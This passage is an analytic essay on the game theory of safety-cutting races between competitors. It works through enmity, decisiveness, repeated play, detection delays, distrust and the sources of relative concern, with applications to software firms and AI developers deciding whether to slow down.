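The threshold for e is therefore the lead, which varies from race to race. The lead is at least e with probability (1 − e/μ)ⁿ. If μ is 1 and the enmity e is 0.2, the leader can maintain full safety in 64% of races between two teams but only 33% of races among five, because the lead is usually smaller when more teams compete.

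The table gives the probability of disaster under all three conditions, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost 0 | 0% | 33% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | Almost 0 | 0% | 17% | Almost 0% |
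| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The outcome is always safest when teams don't know whether they are strong or weak, because they then can't tell when they have little to lose by taking a risk.

Whether teams should also know each other's capability depends on the parameters. In the table, publishing everyone's capability does no harm and often helps, because a weak team that can see a much stronger rival gives up. But with μ at 10, two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk rises from 0.75% when teams know only their own capability to 4.9% when they know both. This is because two strong teams can cause trouble under public information if they are close in capability, whereas under private information both teams have to be weak, which is rare when capabilities range so widely.

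### Adding luck

All of these results assume that the competitor with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for a race between two states. A state's odds of winning are exp(m × its lead in score), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2 and a 73% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the one above.

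Luck restores a threshold even when each state knows only its own capability. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both keep full safety. Lowering its safety by a small ε raises that chance by mP(1 − P)ε. Winning instead of losing is worth e, and the extra risk costs Pε, so the cut does not pay if

em(1 − P) ≤ 1

Since 1 − P is always below 1, an enmity of 1/m or less is low enough, whatever the states' capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not state this threshold, but it follows from their assumptions. It is 0.5 when m is 2 and 0.1 when m is 10, and it approaches zero only as the race becomes perfectly decisive. The original model has no such threshold because it assumes that a tiny advantage always wins. Few markets work like that, though a contract that goes to the first company to release a feature might come close.

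Luck also affects whether secrecy makes a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, which of the two is more dangerous changes at an m of 6. A state that knows it is level with its rival has the strongest incentive to take risks, and that incentive also weakens fastest when effort no longer determines the result.

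The next version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. This brings it closer to the case of A and B, whose software is in use at the same time. Suppose the loser's safety counts for as much as the winner's, μ is 1, neither state knows any capabilities, and the highest score wins. The formula then implies that full safety holds up to an enmity of 0.4, down from 0.5. A losing state's carelessness still does some damage, but it damages the rival's success, which the losing state values at only 1 − e. A state therefore takes less care than it would if all the risk came with winning.

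### Evidence from races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States began a rapid buildup. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They treat this as a case of a state that believed it was weak and could not see its rival's real position. Their example of close rivals with public information is the space race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to give new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to move slowly.

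These cases illustrate the mechanism but can't test it, because there is only one case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private). The missile case is also about how many weapons a country built, and building weapons faster is not the same as cutting safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Being behind can therefore make a competitor more careful if it has little hope of winning or doesn't much mind losing.

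The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* did the opposite, taking more risks when they fell behind. That agrees with the enmity model, in which the weaker of two teams takes less care whenever teams know their own capabilities. But the researchers found this effect in an exploratory analysis they had not preregistered, and the risk in their experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster in the enmity model hurts everyone. Every treatment also used the same rival and the same incentive to outpace it, so the experiment can't show whether the players who fell behind disliked being behind or simply wanted the prize.

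## Repeated play, unequal weights and distrust

A and B could drop or restore their reviews every year, so a company that cuts this year faces its rival's response next year. With the original payoffs (10 each if both keep the review, 9 for the company that cuts and 6 for the other if only one cuts, 5 each if both cut), both cut at any weight above 0.25 if they choose only once. If they expect to go on competing, both may keep the review at much higher weights.

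### How repetition protects the review

Suppose each company keeps its review until the other cuts, then drops its own for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. At a weight of 0.5, A's utility is 5 each year both keep the review. If A cuts, it gets 6 that year and 2.5 each year after.

A's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which is what a unit of utility next year is worth to it today. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission on how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement, sets δ equal to 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate. δ is lower if A doubts that it will still be competing with B next year.

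Cutting raises A's utility by λd − c this year. From next year on it costs A (1 − λ)(c + d) a year, the loss in utility from a race. A keeps its review if

λd − c ≤ (1 − λ)(c + d) × δ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (λd − c)/(d − λc)

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an AI, gives a general condition for that game that leads to the same result. With c = 1 and d = 4, the discount factor must be at least 0.29 when the weight is 0.5 and at least 0.62 when the weight is 0.75. An interest rate of 60% would still meet the second threshold.

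With repeated play, the review can survive up to a weight of (c + δd)/(d + δc). This limit is c/d when the companies care nothing for the future and approaches 1 as they become more patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is 0.94, compared with 0.25 for a single choice.

At a weight of 1, the required discount factor is also 1, so no real company is patient enough. The threatened punishment is a race, which leaves the gap at zero, so it does not deter a company that cares only about the gap.

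Repetition makes oversight possible but does not guarantee it. If each company expects the other to cut oversight every year, cutting every year is still an equilibrium, however patient they are. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory gives little basis for predicting which equilibrium an industry will settle on. Repetition can even create the dilemma. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones and do worse overall only if the accumulated risk is high enough.

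### Cuts that nobody notices

B can see A's prices, but it can't see whether an engineer read A's code. Suppose B takes T years to notice a cut. A then enjoys its advantage for T years before the race begins, and since Ivaldi and colleagues weigh profits T periods away by δ to the power T, the condition becomes

δ^T ≥ (λd − c)/(d − λc)

The table gives the longest delay at which both companies would still keep their reviews.

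| λ | δ needed if B notices after a year | Longest delay if δ is 0.9 | Longest delay if δ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 11.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 4.6 years | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.7 years | 3 months |
| 1 | 1 | None | None |

A discount factor as low as 0.5 would suit a company that sees an even chance of the market changing completely within a year. In such a market, B would have to notice quickly.

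*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate when they learn of each other's choices late. However, *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) gives an example in which delay shrinks the set of possible equilibria for moderately patient players.

B might also never notice A's cut. If δ is 0.9 and B has the same chance of noticing in each year that the cut continues, that chance has to be at least 4% to deter A at a weight of 0.5, 18% at 0.75 and 58% at 0.9. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies trigger arrangements to AI governance and includes a detection probability, but measures neither that probability nor the discount factor. Its condition also leaves out false alarms. B could mistake an ordinary bad release for a sign that A had dropped its review,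 and a grim trigger would then end both reviews even though A hadn't cut anything.

### When one company cares more than the other

B's weight does not appear in λd − c, so whether a cut raises A's utility in a single choice depends only on A's own weight. Suppose A's weight is 0.1 and B's is 0.5. B cuts its review, but A keeps its own, because A's utility is 5.1 if it keeps the review and 4.5 if it cuts too. A ends the year with $6 million and B with $9 million, so A bears four fifths of their combined loss.

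Repetition helps less here than it does for two companies with a weight of 0.5. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that retaliation has to be in the retaliator's own interest when the time comes. A would lose by permanently dropping its review, so B has no reason to expect it to. A's lack of rivalry limits the damage in a single year, but it also lets B treat A the same way every year.

A can still protect itself with a shorter punishment. Suppose that after any cut both companies go without review for one year and then restore it, and that the punishment year starts again if either company keeps reviewing during it. A loses 0.6 units of utility that year by following through, but refusing would delay the return to normal, so A follows through if its discount factor is at least 0.13. B gains 1 by cutting and loses 2.5 in the punishment year, so a discount factor of 0.4 is enough to deter it.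 The scheme works only if both companies can rebuild a review team after a year, which the loss of reviewing skill might prevent.

A also benefits if B doesn't know A's weight. If B believes A will retaliate permanently with probability q, B keeps its review as long as qδ is at least 0.29. At a discount factor δ of 0.9, a 32% chance of retaliation is enough.

When both weights are above 0.25, the higher one determines whether a grim trigger works. Two companies with weights of 0.7 need a discount factor of 0.55, but a pair with weights of 0.5 and 0.9, which have the same average, needs 0.84. Guigou and de Lamirande (2015), in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, reach the opposite conclusion about managers who collude to restrict output and have the same utility function as A and B. By their formula, two managers with weights of 0.5 need a discount factor of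 0.61, while managers with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 need only 0.59. Raising either manager's weight still makes collusion harder, and Matsumura and Matsushima, in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior*, also found that relative concern destabilises collusion.

The difference comes from what the competitors can adjust. The colluding managers can divide the market unevenly. In that example, the more rivalrous manager gets 60% of sales, which leaves it less to gain by defecting. A and B cannot make a similar deal unless it also covers B's customers, prices or contracts.

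### Races that start from fear

With the payoffs used so far, A's best single choice doesn't depend on what it expects B to do. Now suppose customers ask for fewer refunds once every supplier's code is unreliable, so that each company ends with $7 million instead of $5 million when both cut. The other payoffs stay the same.

- If B keeps its review, cutting takes A from 10 to 9 and B from 10 to 6, so A's utility changes by 4λ − 1.
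- If B cuts, cutting takes A from 6 to 7 and B from 9 to 7, so A's utility changes by 1 + 2λ.

Below a weight of 0.25, A loses by cutting first and gains by following, which makes this an assurance game. Let p be the probability that A gives to B cutting. A cuts if p(1 + 2λ) is greater than (1 − p)(1 − 4λ), or

p > (1 − 4λ)/(2 − 2λ)

A company with no concern for relative standing cuts oversight only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to cut. At a weight of 0.1 on relative standing, a 1/3 probability that the rival will cut is enough. At 0.2, a probability of 1/8 is enough, and at 0.25 the company needs no suspicion of its rival.

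So companies that distrust each other may cut oversight even when the weight is well below the tipping weight. Solving the same condition for λ gives the weight at which A starts cutting when it has suspicion p, (1 − 2p)/(4 − 2p). A 10% suspicion lowers this weight from 0.25 to 0.21, and a 25% suspicion lowers it to 0.14.

Suspicion can also escalate. Suppose neither company knows the other's weight, and each weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.26. Only one company in 26 is above 0.25 and sure to cut, but the chance of facing one is enough to make every company above 0.235 cut as well. That raises the chance of facing a cut to 9.5%, which makes every company above 0.213 cut. The chance rises to 18%, then 33%, then 60%, at which point even a company with no relative concern cuts. The only equilibrium is a race in which both companies are certain to cut, although 92% of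 such pairs would have been in an assurance game had they known each other's weights.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved that an arms race can start this way. In their model nearly every player prefers that neither side arms, but a few always prefer to arm. Under some conditions the only equilibrium is a race with probability one. But if the two sides can talk first, and the chance of meeting a player who always arms is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which they almost always avoid the race, even though the talk is not binding.

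Suspicion can spread from company to company only if some have weights just below the tipping weight. If one company in 26 had a weight above 0.25 and all the others had a weight of 0.1, the others would need a suspicion of 1/3 before they had reason to cut their reviews, so they could keep them. Judging the danger of a race started by fear therefore requires knowing how weights are distributed, not just their average.

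Repetition has the opposite effect, because a company that cuts out of fear may start the race it was afraid of. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, includes both effects in a model of states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Each state's cost of arming is private and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose arming alone gains a state 0.2, and being the only one unarmed costs it 0.7. States with a cost below 0.2 would like to arm whatever the other does, and those with a cost above 0.7 never arm. By Balsgaard's formulas, 40% of states arm if they choose only once, twice as many as would arm without fear. If the choice repeats with a discount factor of 0.9 and states use a trigger strategy to punish arming, only 8.5% arm at the start.

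If the share of states that are pacifists, who never arm, rises from 30% to 40%, the effect depends on whether the game is repeated. In the single choice, the change calms everyone, and the share of states that arm falls from 40% to 33%. In the repeated game, that share rises from 8.5% to 10.6%, because an aggressive state is more likely to get away with arming. Similarly, if A or B publicly promised to keep the review whatever happens, the promise could reassure a nervous rival but tempt an ambitious one.

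Balsgaard thinks the fear of setting off a race explains why only nine states had nuclear weapons in 2015, although forecasters in the 1960s had expected 15 to 25 by the end of the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could also explain the low number, and the model can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How far firms go before they stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Both answers fit an assurance game, though a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same without giving anything up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask when firms would actually stop.

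In their model, two firms advance their technology at a constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives, depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. The firms maximise absolute profit, and racing is profitable in itself, like a cut with a negative own cost, so a firm has reason to race even if it puts no weight on relative standing.

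If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the leading firm ends up between two limits:

- **The ceiling** is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if the rival stopped. There, the proportional gain in profit from going on no longer exceeds the hazard. Neither firm goes past it, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.
- **The floor** is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start.

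In one of their examples, the firms divide a prize according to who is ahead. With one set of parameters, the floor is 1.9 units of technology and the ceiling is 3.5. If the firms always split the prize evenly, both would stop at 1.0. Competition for share therefore leads them to accept a hazard of 0.43 to 0.8 per unit of time instead of 0.3, even though neither firm minds the other's success.

Relative concern can be added, although Fudenberg and Koh do not do so. In another of their examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own technology and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's, and the hazard is a constant η. Suppose the rival has stopped and the two are level. Going on then has an own cost of −α, a rival loss of β and a shared harm of η, so the formula (c + h)/(d + h) gives

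λ* = (η − α)/(η + β)

With their values of 0.5 for α, 0.25 for β and 1 for η, the tipping weight is 0.4. A firm with a lower weight stops at once, while one with a higher weight continues until its lead is worth protecting. If time is measured in years, a firm with a weight of 1 continues for another 1.2 years, which brings a 70% chance of disaster.

### When faster detection hurts

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the risk of disaster continues. In the same example, with a discount rate of 10% a year, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 years. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

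Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop, and they find three zones.

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, two willing firms may both stop at once or both race forever.
- With high trust, the chance that two willing firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing to stop.

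Suppose a firm believes there is about an 8.3% chance (odds of 9 to 100) that its rival is willing to stop. The firm's future is worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both stop now, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops and the rival never does. The table shows what the firm can expect from four plans.

| Average delay in noticing a stop | Stop on an agreed date | Wait to see the rival stop | Stop first, without an agreement | Race forever |
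|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 3.3 years, the firm does best to stop on the agreed date, since waiting for proof would mean years of further risk. With a delay of one year, it does better to wait for proof. The rival reasons the same way, so the agreement collapses, and both race because stopping first is still worth less than racing. With a delay of six months, stopping first beats racing forever, because a willing rival would follow soon enough. Waiting for proof becomes better than stopping on the agreed date when the delay falls below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes better than racing when it falls below about 7 months. Halving a three-year delay could therefore make a race certain where a stop had been possible.

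A chance of 8.3% can matter because these parameters make a joint stop worth more than eight times as much as a race. The protection in the high-trust zone is also weak near its edge. In the bottom row, the upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever is still 90%. For that limit to fall to 1%, each firm would have to believe there was a 46% chance that the other was willing.

The ceiling and the trust zones both depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent and ends the risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming could sustain an earlier stop or a race beyond the ceiling. If the risk remained after both firms had stopped, a high but steady risk would not end the race, because a firm would bear it whether it raced or stopped.

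### When firms slow down without a regulator

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) when profit-maximising firms would slow down unprompted. In their model, each firm now chooses its speed at every moment and can resume after a pause. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold.

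The answer depends on how the hazard above the threshold compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Suppose a year of development at top speed raises a firm's own profit by about 30% and lowers its rival's by about 25%, and g is one half. If both firms race, both firms' profits grow by 5% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 2.5%.

- **Below a hazard of 2.5% a year**, the firms race. The growth they would give up by slowing down is worth more to them than the safety.
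- **Between 2.5% and 15%**, both prefer to slow down together, but racing and pacing are both equilibria. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of its own 30% growth.
- **Above 15%**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every opportunity is not, because a leading firm would rather spend some time at the safety threshold even if its rival never slowed.

A firm that is ahead may have to pause until its rival catches up, and it will do this only if it isn't too far above the threshold.

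In the lowest range, both firms want to race, so they are not in a dilemma with each other. They count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted social losses would slow down more readily.

In the middle range, a grim trigger can support pacing. Both firms keep to the safety threshold until either departs from it, and then they race forever. Unlike A and B, these firms can respond at once, so this works whenever each firm prefers pacing to a race.

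A rival responds later if firms develop models internally before deploying them. A firm could then race in secret and build a lead that its rival never closes. In the invented example, with a discount rate of 10% a year, pacing survives a lag of up to 6 months at a hazard of 3%, 2.6 years at 5% and 8.9 years at 10%. At hazards above 15%, it survives any lag. Secrecy therefore does most harm when the technology is only moderately dangerous, and that is also when an outside evaluator who reported on internal models would help most.

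## Finding out why a competitor cares about its standing

Suppose dropping its code review costs A $1 million and B $4 million, and A drops it anyway. By the formula, A's relative weight must be above 0.25. This may be because A's managers enjoy beating B, because they expect this year's lead to bring in profits later, or because their bonuses depend on B's results. Or perhaps nobody at A thinks about B, and A is still in business because companies with its habits outlasted the others. These causes can all produce the same weight this year but different weights next year, after a change of managers, a new bonus scheme or the arrival of more competitors.

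### Enjoying a lead or disliking a rival

Introductory economics usually assumes that firms want only profit. Dollars & Sense's *Pursuing Profits—or Power?* (2013) points out that Thorstein Veblen, John Maynard Keynes and Fred Hirsch all saw relative position as a key economic motive. It is harder to show that this motive explains a particular choice. Yeung and Quek's *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* reports a survey experiment, run during the US-China trade war, which found that when both sides gain from trade, people want to gain more than their foreign partner. Pride could explain this, but so could fear of what a richer rival might do later.

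A manager who wants power can also look like one who wants to be ahead. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), many subjects valued the ability to determine other people's outcomes for its own sake. A manager like that might rather buy B than outsell it, and would gain little from dropping the review unless doing so gave A some control over B.

### A lead that pays off later

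Grieco made concern about the gap part of what a state wants. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead traced it to the constraints states face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares Powell's approach with how economists treat firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both want profit, and they explain the firms' different behavior by the markets they are in.

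In an invented extension of Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units from an agreement, its partner expects 60, and the state cares only about its own total. The partner's extra 35 units would make it strong enough to attack and take 40 units from the state. If the partner would lose 50 units by attacking, it won't attack, so the state accepts the agreement. If it would lose only 20, it will attack and leave the state 15 units worse off than it was before the agreement, so the state refuses. Fitting Grieco's formula to these decisions would give a k below 0.71 in the first case and above 0.71 in the second, although the state wanted the same thing both times.

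In the 1993 exchange by Grieco and colleagues, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. The two positions are compatible, since a state can fear its neighbour and also resent it.

Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, objects that a state can respond to a threat by arming. As long as arming doesn't use up its whole gain from trade, the state is better off trading. If the state in the example could deter the attack by spending 10 of its 25 units on defence, it would accept the agreement and keep 15. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, model countries that divide their resources between consumption, future production and future military strength, and ask when the effect on the balance of power makes trade unappealing to one of them.

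The same reasoning gives A a relative weight even if it cares only about money. Suppose each dollar by which A leads B this year will bring A v dollars of later profit, in today's money, at B's expense, and that a deficit will cost A the same amount per dollar. A's total payoff is then

π + v(π − π(rival))

If each dollar of lead brings in v dollars later, the formula that adds a weight β on the gap applies with β = v, which is equivalent to λ = v/(1 + v). Cutting review costs A $1 million now and puts it $3 million ahead, so the cut pays when 3v is greater than 1. A purely self-interested company would therefore drop its review if each dollar of lead brought in more than 33 cents later.

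If being ahead and being behind have different effects later, v splits into the separate weights on each. A state that fears attack only when it is weaker has a weight on being behind and none on being ahead, so it would never cut oversight first. In a market where the leader attracts ever more customers, a competitor also has a weight on being ahead.

Morrow's objection applies to companies too. If v is 0.5, a $3 million deficit costs A $1.5 million later. But if A could keep its customers by spending $300,000 on better service, the deficit would cost it only 10 cents per dollar. If B could protect itself the same way, a lead would bring A nothing, and neither company would have reason to cut oversight.

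### Counting the same lead twice

A competitor's own cost c and its rival's loss d can cover this year alone or include later profits. If they include later profits, adding a weight on standing that comes from those profits would count them twice.

Suppose v is 0.2. A's $3 million lead will then bring it $0.6 million later, at B's expense. Over the whole period, the cut costs A $0.4 million and B $4.6 million. A therefore loses money by cutting, and it will keep its review if it has no desire to beat B for its own sake.

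| Payoffs used | Tipping weight | A's relative weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year only | 0.25 | 0.17, from the value of the lead | A keeps the review |
| This year and later | 0.09 | 0 | A keeps the review |
| This year and later, with the lead counted twice | 0.09 | 0.17 | A cuts the review (wrong) |

This mistake is easy to make if one person estimates the payoffs from a long-term business plan and another infers the weight from A's behavior in past years.

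A company can still have both motives. If A's managers also put a weight of 0.1 on B's total payoff because they dislike B, that exceeds 0.09 and A will cut oversight, though neither the dislike nor the later profit would have been enough alone.

### When a disaster would end the competition

Ordinary shared harm, such as a regulator's charge on both companies, does not distinguish a company that wants a lead for later profit from one that wants the lead for its own sake. Such harm does not change what the lead is worth later, so when β equals v, the same amount of it stops either kind of company.

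The equivalence breaks when the disaster would also destroy the future in which the lead pays off. Suppose each company expects $50 million of later profit if both keep their reviews, and dropping one review adds a probability q that both companies close at the end of the year. A company that wants a lead for later profit cuts if

3v(1 − q) > 1 + 50q

For a company that wants the lead itself, the condition is

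3β > 1 + 50q

The factor 1 − q is missing because this company has already had the satisfaction of finishing the year ahead. The table shows the highest added risk of closure at which each kind of company would still cut oversight.

| λ | v or β | Company that wants later profit | Company that wants the lead itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.8% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34% | 52% |
| 0.94 | 16.7 | 49% | 98% |
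| 1 | No finite value | Not possible | Any risk |

The motive matters a great deal when the weight is close to 1, but it makes almost no difference at 0.5, because there both kinds of company fear losing their own $50 million. A company that wants profit can't have a v above 16.7 here, because B has only $50 million of later profit to lose. Even at that limit, A is risking its own $50 million to win B's, and will not do so at even odds. The limit would be higher if a monopoly were worth more than the two companies' combined profits, but some risk short of certainty would always stop A. A company that cares only about the gap has no such limit.

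A high weight inferred from everyday competition may therefore greatly overstate the risk that a competitor would accept in a race that could end in catastrophe. If the weight comes from later profit, the model should directly include that profit and its loss in a catastrophe.

### Pay that depends on rivals' results

*The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) cites a 1982 result by Bengt Holmström on why owners might base a manager's pay on how the firm does relative to others. When owners can't see how hard a manager works, and the same shocks affect every firm in the industry, comparing firms helps separate the manager's effort from luck. If demand for software collapses, firms A and B both do badly, and A's manager should not lose a bonus for it.

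Suppose A's manager receives 1% of A's profit minus 0.5% of B's. This contract has a relative weight of 0.5. If both companies keep their reviews, the bonus is $50,000. If only A cuts them, the bonus is 1% of $9 million minus 0.5% of $6 million, or $60,000. The manager need not feel any hostility towards B to earn an extra $10,000 from a decision that costs A's owners $1 million.

### When caring about a rival earns more money

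Owners might also choose such a contract to change how the rival behaves. Koçkesen and colleagues describe models by John Vickers (1984) and by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) in which firms choose how much to produce. In these models, a firm that gives some weight to relative profit or sales earns more in absolute terms than rivals that only maximise profit.

For example, suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their combined output, with no costs. If both maximise profit, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose Firm 2's manager instead maximises Firm 2's profit minus half of Firm 1's. Firm 2 produces more, because extra output lowers the price that Firm 1 receives. Firm 1 knows this and cuts its output to keep the price from falling too far.

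| Firm 1's weight | Firm 2's weight | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

In the last row, both owners choose their manager's weight to maximise their own profit. Each chooses one third, and both earn less than if both had chosen zero. One third is above A's tipping weight of 0.25, so a manager hired on such a contract to compete on output would also drop the code review, unless the owners kept that decision for themselves.

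Koçkesen and colleagues prove that the owner of one such firm gains by giving the manager some weight on relative profit, even when demand and costs are not linear. The proof requires the rival to know about the contract, since a secret one would give it no reason to produce less. The rival's best reply to higher output must also be to produce less, and the original game must have a single equilibrium in which both firms act alike. They show that when this last condition fails, as in a game of chicken, the player who cares about relative payoff can be the one who gives way and earns less.

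They also prove a broader result for many games in which players copy each other's moves instead of backing off. It shows only that the player who cares about relative payoff earns more than the other player in the same equilibrium, and the player with this concern may still earn less than it would have without it. Suppose two firms with no costs choose prices, and each sells 12 − 2 × its own price + the other's price. If both maximise profit, each earns 32. If Firm 2's manager has a weight of 0.5, Firm 2 cuts its price and Firm 1 responds by cutting its own. Firm 2 then earns about 31 and Firm 1 about 30.

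A and B are in a similar position. If only A cares enough about beating B to cut review, it beats B but ends with $9 million instead of $10 million. B keeps its review whether or not A cuts, so A gets no concession from B by being rivalrous. A's owners would profit from hiring a rivalrous manager only if B responded in some other way, perhaps by giving up customers worth more than $1 million to A.

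### Selection without a motive

Even if nobody at A wants to beat B, the market may favour companies that behave as if they want to beat their rivals. Investors might move their money to whichever company had the better year, or managers might copy the leading company. Koçkesen and colleagues argue that when profitability decides which firms enter and leave an industry, firms that care about relative profit can drive out those that don't.

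Biologists have studied this as the evolution of spite. In the usual model of evolution, which compares each strategy's payoff with the average for a large population, spite does not evolve because it lowers the spiteful individual's own payoff. Morgan and Steiglitz, whose work Karev describes, made selection depend on the difference between an individual's payoff and its opponent's. Their "degree of spite" runs from 0 in the usual model to 1 in theirs. In these models, the weight λ describes how selection works, and the individuals may have no preferences at all.

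Karev also describes a 2011 result by Christian Hilbe for selection within random groups of N individuals. It is the same as selection in a large population if each individual's payoff is

(1 − 1/N) × own payoff − (1/N) × opponent's payoff

Dividing by 1 − 1/N gives a relative weight of 1/(N − 1). The weight is 1 in groups of two, 0.5 in groups of three and 0.25 in groups of five. With a tipping weight of 0.25, dropping the review would spread in groups of two to four companies, but not in groups larger than five. This matches the earlier result for rivals that share a fixed loss.

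Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, reach a similar conclusion about small populations. They call a strategy insuperable if no opponent can score more than the player who uses it, and they show that selection in a small enough population favours such strategies even when they lower everyone's payoff. Cutting the review is insuperable for A and B. In their model of a population of two, one member dies at random and is replaced by a copy of one of the two, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff. If A has cut its review and earns 9, while B has not and earns 6, cutting has a 60% chance of taking over.

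One of their examples closely resembles the review. Each of N players can put a dollar into a pool, which is then multiplied by r and divided equally among them all. If r is 6 and there are four players, each dollar returns $1.50 to the player who contributed it, so contributing is profitable. But it also returns $1.50 to everyone else, so a player who keeps the dollar always finishes a dollar ahead of one who contributes. Selection therefore favours keeping the dollar, although everyone would be richer if all contributed.

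How small a population has to be depends on the game. Chalub and Souza simulated a contest for a prize worth 3. Players either fight or give way, and losing a fight lowers a player's payoff by 10. A single fighter had a better than random chance of taking over only in populations of 13 or fewer.

Karev's simulations are less helpful for judging companies. He let populations with different degrees of spite compete in several prisoner's dilemmas. In one, the population without spite took over, and in another the most spiteful did. When everyone defects, each player gets 1 in the first game and −2 in the second. The model multiplies the opponent's payoff by the degree of spite and subtracts the result from a population's growth, so a negative payoff for the opponent speeds growth up. By Karev's formula, adding 3 to every payoff in the second game should make selection favour the population without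 spite there too, but it would not change a tipping weight.

Other evolutionary models let players choose rationally but allow selection to shape what they want. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reviews work in which spite is stable when each player's actions harm the other, although two spiteful players both end up worse off than two selfish ones. As with the managers' contracts, spite survives because the other player knows about it and adjusts. Two kinds of newcomer can upset this result:

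- A player who commits to a fixed action and ignores the other's preferences can't be pushed into a concession.
- A player who acts spitefully towards spiteful players but cooperates with its own kind can invade the population. Biologists call this a secret handshake.

The paper argues that complicated strategies take effort to learn and use, which keeps the secret handshake out. In a single game, that effort also favours a simple fixed action over spite. Across many different games, though, spite can return if working out a separate rule for each one takes enough effort. A company that always tries to beat its rivals might do well overall and still lose money by applying that habit to code review.

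### Telling the sources apart

| Source of the weight | What would lower it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for status or dislike of a rival | New managers or a different rival | A pays to harm B even in a market it is about to leave |
| Later profit | Leads that fade or are cheap to reverse | A loses interest in its lead as the market nears its end |
| Pay | A bonus based only on A's own profit | Managers gain from cuts that cost the owners money |
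| Selection | More competitors, or investors who ignore rankings | Companies that kept their reviews earned well but closed or lost funding |

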